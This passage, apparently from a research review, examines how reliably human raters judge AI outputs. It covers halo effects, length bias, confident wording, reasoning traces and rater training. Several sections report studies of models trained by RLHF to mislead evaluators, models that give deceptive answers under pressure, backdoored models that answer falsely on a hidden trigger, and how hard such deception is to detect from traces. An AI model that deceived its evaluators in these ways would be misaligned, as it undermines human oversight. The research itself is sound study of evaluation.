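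Raters easily distinguished complexity and verbosity from helpfulness, but barely distinguished correctness from helpfulness. Correctness is a merit, like rigor and honesty, while complexity and verbosity are neutral descriptions. The high correlation between correctness and helpfulness is therefore more relevant to ratings of reasoning.

*HelpSteer* interprets its correlations as a sign that correctness and coherence influence how helpful a response seems. This is plausible, because wrong answers rarely help anyone, but raters would produce the same correlations if they first decided how helpful a response was and then scored its correctness to match. Other studies have the same ambiguity. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) collected 776 ratings of conversations with voice assistants. Overall satisfaction correlated with task effectiveness (0.78), response quality (0.77)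 and naturalness (0.63). They conclude that effectiveness and quality drive satisfaction, although satisfied users may have rated the other qualities more generously.

The HelpSteer2 figures allow a rough check on this. If agreement between single raters is 0.79 and each published score averages three raters, the Spearman-Brown formula gives those averages a reliability of about 0.92. If a rater's errors on helpfulness were unrelated to the same rater's errors on correctness, the two averages couldn't correlate at more than about 0.92, even if helpfulness and correctness were the same thing. They actually correlate at 0.94. The difference is small, but it suggests that a rater who scored a response too high on one attribute tended to score it too high on the other. This could be a halo effect, or the rater may have missed a false statement and overrated both attributes as a result.

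Agreement rose for two reasons. Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines for difficult cases, such as how to judge helpfulness when the request is unclear. They and their contractor also removed much of the disagreement by keeping only the three ratings of each response that agreed most, dropping raters who often differed from others, and excluding responses whose helpfulness scores were more than two points apart. In all, they excluded about half of the ratings. A developer who hires similar raters and keeps every rating should expect lower agreement than the final figures.

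Agreement on coherence stayed low, but the average score was 3.64 out of 4, so raters had few incoherent responses to agree about. The physicists who labeled reasoning traces had the same problem with coherence.

The newest release, HelpSteer3-Preference (March 2025), no longer includes attribute scores. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked raters only which of two responses was better, by how much, and why, in 10 to 50 words. They recruited people with relevant degrees for science questions and software engineers for code. Weighted kappa was 0.89, again after they had removed outlying ratings and the pairs that raters disagreed about most. Because each pair has only one score, the data can't show whether these specialists would have separated correctness from helpfulness better than earlier raters did.

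Some of the lost detail is in the raters' written comments. *RLBFF* (2025) converts comments from a companion dataset into yes-or-no judgments on specific principles and marks the words that support each judgment. Raters don't have to fill in a row of scales, but the method captures only what they thought worth mentioning.

### From untrained raters to trained ones

Most raters in these studies had no training in telling attributes apart. PRISM and HUMAINE recruited ordinary users online. NVIDIA's raters had guidelines and had to pass a screening, but they had much less preparation than some tasting panels, which practice with reference samples for months.

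Ratings from untrained people are a good guide to what developers will get if they ask users the same questions, and they indicate which attributes a panel leader should expect to be difficult. They can't show that people are unable to learn to tell the attributes apart. For example, untrained tasters would probably call most of the mushroom panel's ten attributes "musty", and a factor analysis of their scores would find a single factor.

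Some training doesn't guarantee that raters will separate qualities, either. In *DeanLLM* (Qian, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), three researchers rated 200 pieces of AI tutors' feedback on student assignments for 16 attributes, including specificity, clarity and tone. They first discussed the definitions, labeled 16 practice items independently (kappa = 0.64) and talked through their disagreements. Even so, they tended to judge each piece of feedback as a whole, whereas a model judge kept the attributes more separate.

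The model judge's scores were more separate, but that did not make them better, since random scores would separate the attributes perfectly. With ordinary prompts, model judges had only limited agreement with the researchers on the quality of the feedback's content. The study can't show whether halo affected the researchers' scores, because Qian and colleagues divided the remaining items among the three researchers and so could not compare one person's clarity scores with another's specificity scores on the same feedback.

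Trained essay raters also give correlated scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) reports correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between traits, but warns that such figures are not by themselves evidence of a halo effect.

A better test of training would have several people score the same traces for rigor and clarity before and after the training. The set would need many traces that are rigorous but hard to read, and many that are clear but unsound. If the training worked, raters who started out like C and D should become more like A and B. Each rater's rigor scores would correlate less with their own clarity scores and more with other raters' rigor scores.

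## Ratings checked against an outside fact

If all raters share a misleading preference, researchers can detect it by comparing the ratings with an independent fact, such as whether a forecast event happened, a program passes its tests, or the experimenter put an error in the reasoning trace.

Comparing ratings with an outside fact gives the strongest evidence on whether the ratings are valid, but only as far as the fact reflects the quality that the raters had to judge. For example, a forecast can be well argued and still turn out wrong, so its outcome is an imperfect check on ratings of its reasoning.

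### Forecasts and the reasons people gave for them

From 2011 to 2015, the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored a tournament in which people estimated the probability of political and economic events. Many forecasters also wrote a short rationale. In the last season, other forecasters rated the usefulness of some of these rationales from 1 to 5. The raters had already forecast the same questions, and their rating scale referred to a checklist of good forecasting habits, such as looking for comparable past cases. They saw each rationale but not the accompanying probability.

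Karvetski and colleagues analyzed 58,104 of these ratings, covering 5,190 rationales. They measured a forecast's accuracy against that of other forecasters:

accuracy = (crowd forecast − outcome)² − (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and the crowd forecast is the median of the previous 11 forecasts. If the crowd says 60%, the forecaster says 80% and the event happens, the accuracy is the crowd's squared error minus the forecaster's, or 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. Comparing with the crowd accounts for differences in question difficulty.

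A rationale's average rating correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of its forecast. Noise in the ratings explains little of this weak correlation. Single ratings were noisy. Among 850 pairs of raters who had both rated at least 100 of the same rationales, the mean kappa was 0.24 and the mean correlation was 0.33. But rationales had about 11 ratings on average, and by the Spearman-Brown formula the mean of 11 such ratings has a reliability of about 0.84. Removing the remaining noise would raise the correlation with accuracy only from 0.07 to about 0.08.

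Nothing predicts the accuracy of single forecasts well, largely because of luck. Events with a true probability of 10% still happen one time in ten, so a good forecast can score badly. Even forecasters' accuracy in the previous season had an average correlation of only 0.13 with the accuracy of their single forecasts.

The rationales contained information about accuracy that was not reflected in the ratings. Karvetski and colleagues had a language model, GPT-4o, score each rationale from 0 to 2 on sixty patterns of reasoning, such as confirmation bias and statistical reasoning. They set each pattern's weight using the first three seasons, then applied the weights to the fourth. The resulting score correlated with accuracy at 0.23, about three times as strongly as the human ratings did.

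This wasn't an even contest between people and a model, for three reasons:

- The researchers chose the weights to predict accuracy, while the raters were judging usefulness.
- GPT-4o saw the probability forecast and the raters didn't. In the researchers' main analysis, the pattern with the largest weight was whether the forecast matched the rationale, which nobody can judge without seeing the forecast.
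- The events happened years before GPT-4o's training data ends, so the model may have known how they turned out.

A second dataset deals with the last of these. It has 42,809 rationales for forecasts about events in 2025, too late for GPT-4o to have learned the outcomes. The table shows correlations with accuracy in both datasets, for single forecasts and for each forecaster's average:

| Dataset | Compared | Human ratings | Model-scored patterns |
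|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, last season | Single forecasts | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Tournament, last season | Forecasters | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Events in 2025 | Single forecasts | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Events in 2025 | Forecasters | 0.33 | 0.46 |

For single forecasts about 2025, human ratings did slightly better than the model-scored patterns. These raters scored how much a rationale helped them update their own forecast, which may be easier to judge than how well it follows a checklist. But the questions, the forecasters and the measure of accuracy also differed, so the cause is unclear.

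Ratings were much more informative about forecasters than about single forecasts, since luck partly averages out over many questions. In the tournament, the gap between the correlations of 0.40 and 0.50 could be due to chance, because only 141 forecasters had ten or more rated rationales. When Karvetski and colleagues included all 409 forecasters with at least one, the correlations differed clearly, at 0.26 and 0.42.

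### What the raters rewarded

The tournament raters favored long rationales (the correlation of 0.62 from the first section), although length was almost unrelated to the accuracy of individual forecasts. Raters in the second dataset also favored long rationales, and length correlated with their ratings more strongly than any other variable, at 0.53.

Raters were right about the direction of many other cues. They tended to give higher ratings to rationales with verifiable facts and lower ratings to oversimplified ones, and accuracy tended to vary with these cues in the same directions. Raters erred mainly in how much weight they gave each cue. When Karvetski and colleagues used length and the reasoning patterns together to predict ratings, length had the largest weight. When they predicted accuracy instead, extreme confidence, such as writing that an event "will" happen, had the largest weight,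 which was negative. Extreme confidence had almost no effect on ratings.

Length can be a useful cue. Across the whole tournament, forecasters who wrote more were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.24), perhaps because they put in more effort. A rater who has noticed this pattern could be right about forecasters in general but still make mistakes when using length to compare single rationales.

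These correlations probably don't apply to reasoning traces, because people wrote the rationales. Luck plays little part in whether a math answer is correct, so ratings of a math trace could correlate with correctness much more strongly than 0.07. Raters' preference for length is more likely to carry over, and it could distort ratings of traces more. A language model can write another 200 words with much less effort than a person, so length is weaker evidence of care.

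### Confident wording

*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. The researchers gave language models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. For comparison, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

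Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers found. The gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. Assertiveness ratings from a separate group correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores.

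Hosking and colleagues also found signs of a halo effect. They showed crowdworkers some answers that a model had written for a different prompt. These answers were irrelevant, but their statements were no less true, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked them as less factual. The researchers suspect that people formed a bad first impression and then expected to find errors.

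The evidence on tone has two weaknesses. The researchers who set the standard knew what they were testing, and the hidden instructions changed what the answers claimed as well as how they sounded. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) largely avoided both problems by planting errors themselves and varying tone only through words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". In the texts they used, a model reasons about whether the behavior in a picture and caption is morally acceptable. They left some texts intact and gave others one kind of error. Each of 800 participants read one text and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

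| Planted error | Participants who reported an error | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5% | |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 0.7 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.5 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.4 |

Here d-prime compares the reports on faulty texts with the false alarms on intact ones:

d′ = z(share of faulty texts reported) − z(share of intact texts reported)

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. If participants are alike and the usual assumptions hold, a d-prime of 0.7 means someone comparing an intact text with one that skips a step would pick the faulty one about 70% of the time. For a contradiction, the figure would be about 85%.

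Missing steps are the most relevant of these errors to rigor, and they were the hardest to detect. The question's wording may be partly responsible, because a participant could notice a missing premise without considering it a "factual or logical error". Participants might detect more missing steps if asked whether each step follows from the ones before it.

Confident wording reduced the odds that a participant would report an error by about 39%, compared with neutral wording. That would lower a 50% chance of reporting one to 38%. Participants' agreement with the moral verdict and their trust in the system hardly changed. The estimate combines faulty and intact texts, so it can't show whether confident wording made errors harder to see or made people less willing to report them.

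### Models trained to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to win human approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), makes its errors harder for raters to detect.

In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. The researchers checked the evaluators' decisions against answers that several readers had chosen without a time limit, and the students' decisions against a full set of tests for each program.

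The training used automatic substitutes for human approval. For the stories, these were two reward models, which predict human judgments. One was trained on evaluations of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward was for passing the two easiest tests.

| Task | Wrong outputs accepted, before training | Wrong outputs accepted, after training | All judgments wrong, before training | All judgments wrong, after training |
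|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made their wrong outputs more convincing. With the specific reward model, evaluators did worse than chance. They didn't seem to be trying less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

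The trained models invented more plausible evidence for wrong answers and contradicted themselves less. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote.

Later work casts doubt on whether ordinary training produces such models. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and found that it cut the stories very short during training. For about 87% of questions, the model didn't have enough of the story to determine the answer. The reward models weren't given the story, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but with the full stories and a newer language model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

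Wen and colleagues reply in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that shortened texts are common in practice. They also say they withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text.

This dispute is about how the misleading outputs arose. Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluations, so their work doesn't undermine the finding that evaluators accepted more wrong answers when the arguments were more polished. But evaluators had only three minutes, and most people would need over ten to read a story of average length, so evaluators had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Raters with enough time to check might do much better.

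### Whether seeing the trace helps

Raters often judge answers they can't check, and a reasoning trace might help them. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates difficult questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an answer from DeepSeek-R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each answer they correctly judged right or wrong.

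| Shown with the question | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 53.8% |
| Answer and full trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 60.4% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75.0% | 58.3% | 58.3% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces are persuasive but not informative. Their figures don't fit this conclusion well, because participants with the trace accepted many more correct answers and hardly any more wrong ones. Participants shown arguments on both sides reached the same overall accuracy by accepting fewer wrong answers. With only 25 people per group, the differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and no group did much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

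### Which step moved the model

People also read traces to find out how a model reached its answer. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence influenced a later one. They found the right answers by deleting sentences:

1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote traces for 15 grade-school math problems.
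2. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence, kept the rest, and had the model write the later "target" sentence again. The model always used its most likely wording, so random variation couldn't change the result.
3. Another language model scored how similar the new sentence was to the original. A score of 2 or less counted as a change and 8 or more as no change. The researchers didn't use the cases in between.

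Each question asked participants which one of four earlier sentences changed a target sentence when deleted. Participants also saw how the changed sentence would begin. The 80 participants, all with university degrees, answered 50 questions each and got 29% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best score was 48%. People who spent longer on a question, or who had a technical background, did no better.

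On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right on only 40% of those questions. Participants got 20.9% right for traces by Qwen, which is worse than guessing, and 37.8% right for traces by DeepSeek. This is what one would expect if readers share an idea of how the sentences connect and that idea is often wrong.

In one problem, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to find his total weekly distance. For the target sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters," the right choice was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because the model started planning instead when the researchers deleted that remark. The earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 meters, is a natural choice but a wrong one, since the model could still find the distance in the problem itself after that sentence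 was deleted.

In another trace, the model calculated a price of $64 and then wrote, "Wait, is that right?" Most participants attributed this question to an earlier calculation, but it depended on the opening sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without that sentence, the model went straight to stating the total.

The test therefore shows very little about whether people can judge rigor. A rater scoring rigor needs to know whether earlier steps support a later one, not whether they caused the model to write it. The restated distance supports the target sentence, even though deleting the distance didn't change what the model wrote. The models had also solved all 15 problems correctly, so the test didn't measure whether people can find errors.

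Deletion is also an imperfect test of which steps influenced the model's answer. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that deleting a single step rarely affects whether a model can reach the correct answer, because it can usually recover what it needs from the other steps. Deleting one sentence at a time could therefore miss an important step that the trace repeats elsewhere.

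Changing the text can also exaggerate a step's influence. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026), editing a step changed a small model's final answer in 88% of cases, but changing the model's internal representation of the step without editing the text did so in only about 77%. Levy and colleagues' use of the most likely wording could exaggerate influence too. If the model is almost equally likely to write either of two sentences, deleting a trivial remark may change which one it writes.

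Even so, the result should worry anyone who reads traces to judge honesty or to oversee a model. They need to know whether the stated reasons produced the answer, and participants could rarely tell which sentence had led to the next, even on grade-school problems.

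## Labelling honesty and deception

A rater can judge the rigor of the trace about 97 by reading it and doing some arithmetic. Honesty is harder to rate because the rater needs to know both what the model answered and what it had grounds to say.

Suppose a user asks a model to write an advert for a new private college, and mentions that few of its graduates find jobs and that it has no well-known partners. The advert could mislead people in three ways:

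- A false statement: "Most of our graduates find work within six months."
- A misleading omission: the advert praises the college's mentoring and never mentions jobs.
- Vague wording: "We are actively expanding our partnerships."

A rater who sees only the advert can't tell that anything is wrong with it. Even a rater who has read the user's message may hesitate to label the omission deceptive, since every advert leaves things out.

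The model may not have intended to deceive anyone. It might have confused this college with another, in which case the advert would still mislead people. Researchers disagree on whether deception requires intent, and the definition they choose determines what raters have to look for.

### Labels that need no judgment of honesty

One solution is to avoid asking raters about honesty. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 models play simple two-player games without telling them to deceive. In the standard version, the model chose A or B, then wrote a message to the other player, who chose last.

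A human rater, who saw only the messages, marked the choice each one claimed as A, B or unknown. A language model did the same. The researchers then compared each claim with the recorded choice of the model that wrote the message. Kappa between the two raters was 0.898. They disagreed on 846 of 12,960 messages, and when a second person labeled those, the two people agreed on 611.

Taylor and Bergen count a mismatch as deception if it would help the model reach its assigned goal, assuming the other player believed the message. They adapt this definition from research on animals, and it doesn't mention intent. For example, a bird that acts injured can deceive a predator whether or not it means to.

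The method works only when there is a record of the truth and the message makes a definite claim, so it misses deception by omission or vague wording. For example, if a model wrote "I'm choosing what seems best for both of us", the raters would mark the claim as unknown, and the message could not count as deceptive however misleading it was.

### Two experts and 600 scenarios

For *DECOR*, Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026) needed labels that covered omission and vagueness too. They took 600 scenarios from DeceptionBench, a collection of situations that push models to deceive. In one, a marketing manager says that similar headphones sell for about $80 and asks what "original price" would make a discount look large. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a "thought" and a response for each scenario.

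Two experts in deception by language models independently labeled every thought and response. Their protocol named three kinds of deception: falsification (inventing facts), concealment (leaving out material risks) and equivocation (using vague framing to mask problems). Kappa was 0.870 for the thoughts and 0.836 for the responses, but it varied by subject. The last two columns give the final labels, after the experts had discussed their disagreements:

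| Domain (120 scenarios each) | Agreement on responses | Kappa on responses | Deceptive responses | Deceptive thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 96.7% | 0.933 | 59 | 51 |
| Healthcare | 95.8% | 0.913 | 46 | 43 |
| Social interactions | 94.2% | 0.877 | 49 | 45 |
| Entertainment | 94.2% | 0.868 | 79 | 70 |
| Education | 78.3% | 0.554 | 51 | 28 |

Education accounts for 26 of the 49 disagreements about responses. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling evasion from simplification. This is plausible because good teachers also leave out complications, and raters may not be able to tell from the wording alone whether an omission helps the student or hides a problem.

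Another explanation is that the experts may have agreed easily when the model had written down its plan, and disagreed when they had to judge the response without it. In the table, at least 23 of the 51 deceptive responses in education came with a thought that the experts did not label deceptive, compared with at least 24 of 233 in the other four domains together. Five domains are too few to test this explanation.

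Raters may also disagree about who is doing the deceiving. In one education scenario, a conference speaker wants to list an award they never won. The model refuses to help, then adds that anyone set on inventing an award should pick an obscure but plausible one. Cai and colleagues treat this response as honest, but another rater could reasonably call it deceptive because it helps the speaker mislead the audience.

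The high kappas match a yes-or-no label, so the three kinds of deception don't explain them. With 91.8% agreement and 47% of responses deceptive, such a label gives a kappa of 0.836, the published figure. The experts therefore agreed on whether a response was deceptive, but the kappas don't show that they agreed on the kind of deception. Agreeing on the kind could be harder, because one statement can deceive in more than one way. For example, "We are actively expanding our partnerships" is vague and also conceals that the college has none.

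The artificial scenarios probably explain more. The prompt states the fact the model is under pressure to hide, and often asks for the deception outright, so the experts knew what to look for. Nearly half the responses were deceptive, which also makes a high kappa more likely. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that deception in real conversations is often subtler and can occur without such pressure.

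### Checking an answer fact by fact

DECOR itself is an automatic detector that turns the comparison between prompt and answer into a procedure. A language model splits the prompt into single facts and gives each a weight, w, from 1 to 3 (decisive). It then scores the response's treatment of each fact from 0 to 1 for manipulation of completeness, truth, relevance and clarity. The average of these four scores is m, and the response's overall score is

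deception index = Σ(w × m) / Σw

When GPT-4o split the prompt into facts and scored the four qualities for each one, a randomly chosen deceptive response scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one 93.5% of the time. The figure was 89.9% when GPT-4o simply judged whether a response was deceptive, and 89.1% when it scored the four qualities without first splitting the prompt into facts. The gain therefore seems to come from going through the facts one by one, not from scoring four qualities.

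Averaging can understate a serious omission. Suppose a prompt contains three facts with weights of 1, 2 and 3, and the response hides the decisive fact, which has weight 3, but is otherwise faultless. That fact gets a 1 for completeness and 0 for the other three qualities, so its m is 0.25. The index is then (3 × 0.25) / 6 = 0.125, on a scale that goes up to 1.

DECOR also missed a response that steered a customer with sensitive skin toward an unsuitable product. The response included a disclosure that the product was not made for sensitive skin, and DECOR scored the response 0 on everything. The experts had labeled it deceptive because it used accurate statements to help the salesperson earn a commission.

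### Impression or intent

Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026), in *Confidently Deceptive*, gave human annotators and a model judge different definitions of deception. Annotators were to label a response deceptive if it leaves the reader with a misleading or incorrect impression, even when each statement is technically true, and were not to infer intent. The model judge, GPT-5-Nano, needed evidence that the model that wrote the response was deliberately misleading someone. It had to consider who was being misled, what false belief the response would create, and what showed that this was more than a mistake.

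The definition for people is hard to apply to mistakes, because an ordinary factual error also leaves an incorrect impression, yet under the instructions an incorrect response is not necessarily deceptive. An annotator who doesn't consider intent has little basis for telling an error from a deception.

Twenty-two students labeled the responses with the prompt and the reasoning trace in view. After the researchers removed items labeled "unclear", 231 remained. The model judge flagged 88.9% of the responses that people called deceptive and cleared 88.6% of the rest, which implies a kappa of about 0.75. This is high agreement between labels based on two different definitions. But the removed items included many of the hardest cases, and Asad and colleagues don't report how often the annotators agreed with one another. Their study therefore can't show whether people apply the impression-based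 definition consistently.

They did compare model judges with one another. Three more models applied GPT-5-Nano's exact instructions to 600 responses, about half of which it had flagged. The shares in the middle column follow from the published agreement figures:

| Model judge | Responses flagged, approximately | Kappa with GPT-5-Nano |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 50% | |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 47% | 0.63 |
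| GPT-5.6 Luna | 45% | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 25% | 0.39 |

Gemini flagged half as many responses as GPT-5-Nano, and GPT-5-Nano also flagged about nine in ten of the responses Gemini flagged. Even if GPT-5-Nano had flagged all of them, the difference in flagging rates would have kept kappa from exceeding 0.50. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much evidence is enough, even though both judges had the same several pages of instructions.

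Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna agreed better with each other, with a kappa of 0.80. But Asad and colleagues note that no true label exists for these responses, so nobody can check which judges are right. Taylor and Bergen's games had a log of what the model had chosen, but there is no such record of whether a model was trying to mislead.

### Asking the model what it believes

Asad and colleagues also asked each model how likely its own answer was to be true and how firmly the model could defend it. In two of the models, low reported belief helped identify responses that GPT-5-Nano had flagged, even when nobody had asked for a false answer. A flagged response received a lower belief rating than an unflagged one 72% to 88% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark.

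When the researchers showed a model its answer again without the original instructions, it still rated flagged answers as much less likely to be true than unflagged ones. This suggests that the models were not just playing a role the prompt had given them.

But a model's reported belief can't reliably replace the missing record. The researchers tested other models that developers had trained to answer falsely whenever a prompt contained a hidden trigger, such as a woman's name. Some of these models rated their false answers about 85% likely to be true on average.

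Readers normally don't see such reports, and a firm answer can persuade them. In 37 of 47 comparisons between two deceptive answers, annotators said the answer the model would defend more firmly was more likely to influence them. The answers also differed in other ways, so firmness may not have been the cause.

### Deception through actions

Intent matters even more when raters label actions, because the same action can be innocent or deceptive. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a version of the game *Among Us* in which eight AI agents move around a 3D world. Two "imposters" secretly kill other players while pretending to help with their chores. An imposter who follows another player may be stalking a victim or just walking the same way.

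Two of the researchers independently labeled the imposters' deceptions in 48 games, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.792. They distinguished 23 kinds of deception, including pretending to do a chore, fleeing after a kill and inventing an alibi.

For many of their actions, imposters wrote a private one-line note stating the purpose, so the raters did not have to infer intent from behavior alone. The raters also knew that an imposter's goal in the game requires deception. They had derived the 23 kinds from their own annotations of the same 48 games, so other raters might agree less on new games. The result shows that two well-informed people can label deception consistently when the agent has written down its purpose.

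### How well people detect each other's lies

Psychologists have long tested people on a harder version of the task, judging whether a stranger they see or hear is lying. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 reports covering 24,483 judges. On average, people were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognized 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

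Those two rates correspond to a d-prime of about 0.2, compared with 0.7 for the steps that Park and colleagues removed from a model's reasoning.

People tend to assume that others are telling the truth. Studies differed more in how suspicious the judges were than in how well they distinguished lies from truths. In studies where judges caught more lies, they usually also doubted more true statements.

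Bond and DePaulo's figures mostly come from tests in which half of the statements were lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyzes their data with attention to this even split and to people's bias toward believing statements. As with flags for rare faults, accusations of lying are less reliable when lies are rare. At the average rates above, about 55% of accusations are correct when half of all statements are lies, but only about 12% are correct when one in ten statements is a lie.

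More recent experiments have not found people much better at detecting lies. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) had 246 people judge true and false personal stories presented as video, audio or a transcript. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, so having only text probably doesn't put raters of AI systems at a disadvantage. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy. In *High confidence, low accuracy* (2026), both younger and older adults detected lies at around chance but overestimated their ability.

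People with a talent for the task are also hard to find. In one experiment in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, judges were right 55.7% of the time. The test reliably measured how credulous each judge was, but not how skilled. A panel leader who used scores on such a test to select raters would be selecting them largely by luck.

### What a rater of AI systems can see

The 54% figure may not apply to people who rate language models, because they can work under much better conditions. In the studies that Bond and DePaulo combined, the typical message lasted 52 seconds, and judges had no training and no aids such as polygraph records. They had to guess what the speaker knew. (Whether training helps is a question for the next section.)

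Investigators usually avoid judging a suspect from an interview alone if they can. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Experiential Criteria for Lie Detection Through a Videotaped Interview* contrasts this with checking the suspect's claims against documents, phone taps or camera footage. A rater who has the prompt, the sources and the trace is more like an investigator with the documents than someone judging a stranger's face. For example, the experts who labeled the DeceptionBench responses could look up the market price of the headphones in the prompt.

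This advantage shrinks when the evidence is missing. If a response includes a claim that the model checked a source, but there is no record of its searches, the rater can only judge how believable the claim sounds.

A reasoning trace can give raters some of the missing evidence about intent. If a model writes that it will keep quiet about a product's side effects and then does so, the rater has strong evidence of intent to deceive. A trace without such a plan is much weaker evidence of honesty, because it may not show what led to the answer. In the sentence-deletion experiment in the previous section, readers could barely tell which earlier sentence had changed a later one.

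Searching traces for suspicious words doesn't solve this. Taylor and Bergen found that four reasoning models wrote longer traces when they went on to misstate their choices. After adjusting for length, they found only mixed evidence that these traces contained more words such as "trick" or "mislead".

In DeceptionBench, experts ultimately labeled 284 responses deceptive, and at least 47 of those came with a "thought" that the experts did not consider deceptive. A rater who took an innocent-looking thought as proof of honesty would have missed all of those responses. The prompt asked the model to write these thoughts, so they may differ from an ordinary reasoning trace.

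## Experiments on training raters

Training can increase agreement between raters with or without making them more accurate. If it raises two raters from 70% to 90% accuracy and they make their mistakes independently, their agreement rises from 58% to 82%. Their agreement would rise even further if a workshop leader persuaded both to call every trace without equations unrigorous, but they might be no better at finding faults.

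To tell these outcomes apart, researchers need items with known answers and a comparison group that does everything except the training, and few experiments have both.

### Short lessons in spotting machine-written text

Experiments that train people to tell whether a person or a language model wrote a text give some idea of what training can do for raters of reasoning, because both tasks require noticing subtle differences between fluent texts. But authorship isn't a quality of reasoning, and researchers know who wrote each text, while they have no comparable record of how rigorous it is.

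Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, gave crowdworkers five passages each from stories, local news or recipes. When the model was GPT-3, untrained crowdworkers were right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Another 1,170 people first received one of three kinds of training:

- Instructions: a note told them to look for repetition and factual errors, and warned that grammar, spelling and style could mislead them.
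- Examples: they judged three practice passages and, after each, saw the right answer and an explanation.
- Comparison: they saw the same three passages, each next to one from the opposite source, and had to pick the machine's. They then got the answer and the explanation.

The table averages the results over the three types of text. The false alarm rates are approximate, because they were calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates on the assumption that the model wrote half of the passages.

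| Training | Judgments that were right | Machine texts caught | Human texts called machine-written | Answers marked "definitely" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 36% | 36% | 50% |
| Instructions | 52% | 39% | 35% | 49% |
| Examples | 55% | 50% | 39% | 65% |
| Comparison | 53% | 50% | 44% | 53% |

After comparison training, people caught many more machine texts but also mistook many more human texts for machine ones. They had mostly become more suspicious, but the training also made them somewhat better at telling the two apart, raising d-prime from about 0 to about 0.3. Comparison training was the only kind with a significant effect overall, and its effect was not significant for stories, news or recipes alone. With about 650 judgments per type of text, the experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

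People trained with examples gained more confidence than accuracy. They said "definitely" 15 percentage points more often but were right only 5 points more often.

The training also changed what people looked at. In samples of 150 comments, the share about content rose from 25% to 50% after the examples, while the share about form fell from 47% to 33%. Paying more attention to content evidently wasn't enough to make their judgments reliable.

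Agreement stayed very low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of at most 0.11. The raters who reached 0.11 had read the instructions and were judging stories. They agreed a little more than untrained readers did, but they still couldn't tell who had written the stories and were right exactly 50% of the time.

Anyone assessing a lie-detection course has to check for the same rise in suspicion. Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly identify 47% of lies and 61% of truths on average. If a course changed those rates to 57% and 51%, its graduates would catch more lies but would still be right 54% of the time on an equal mix of lies and truths. A test consisting mostly of lies would make the course look effective. Practice on the job may not help much either, because an interviewer who believes a liar often never finds out.

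### Finding out the answer each time

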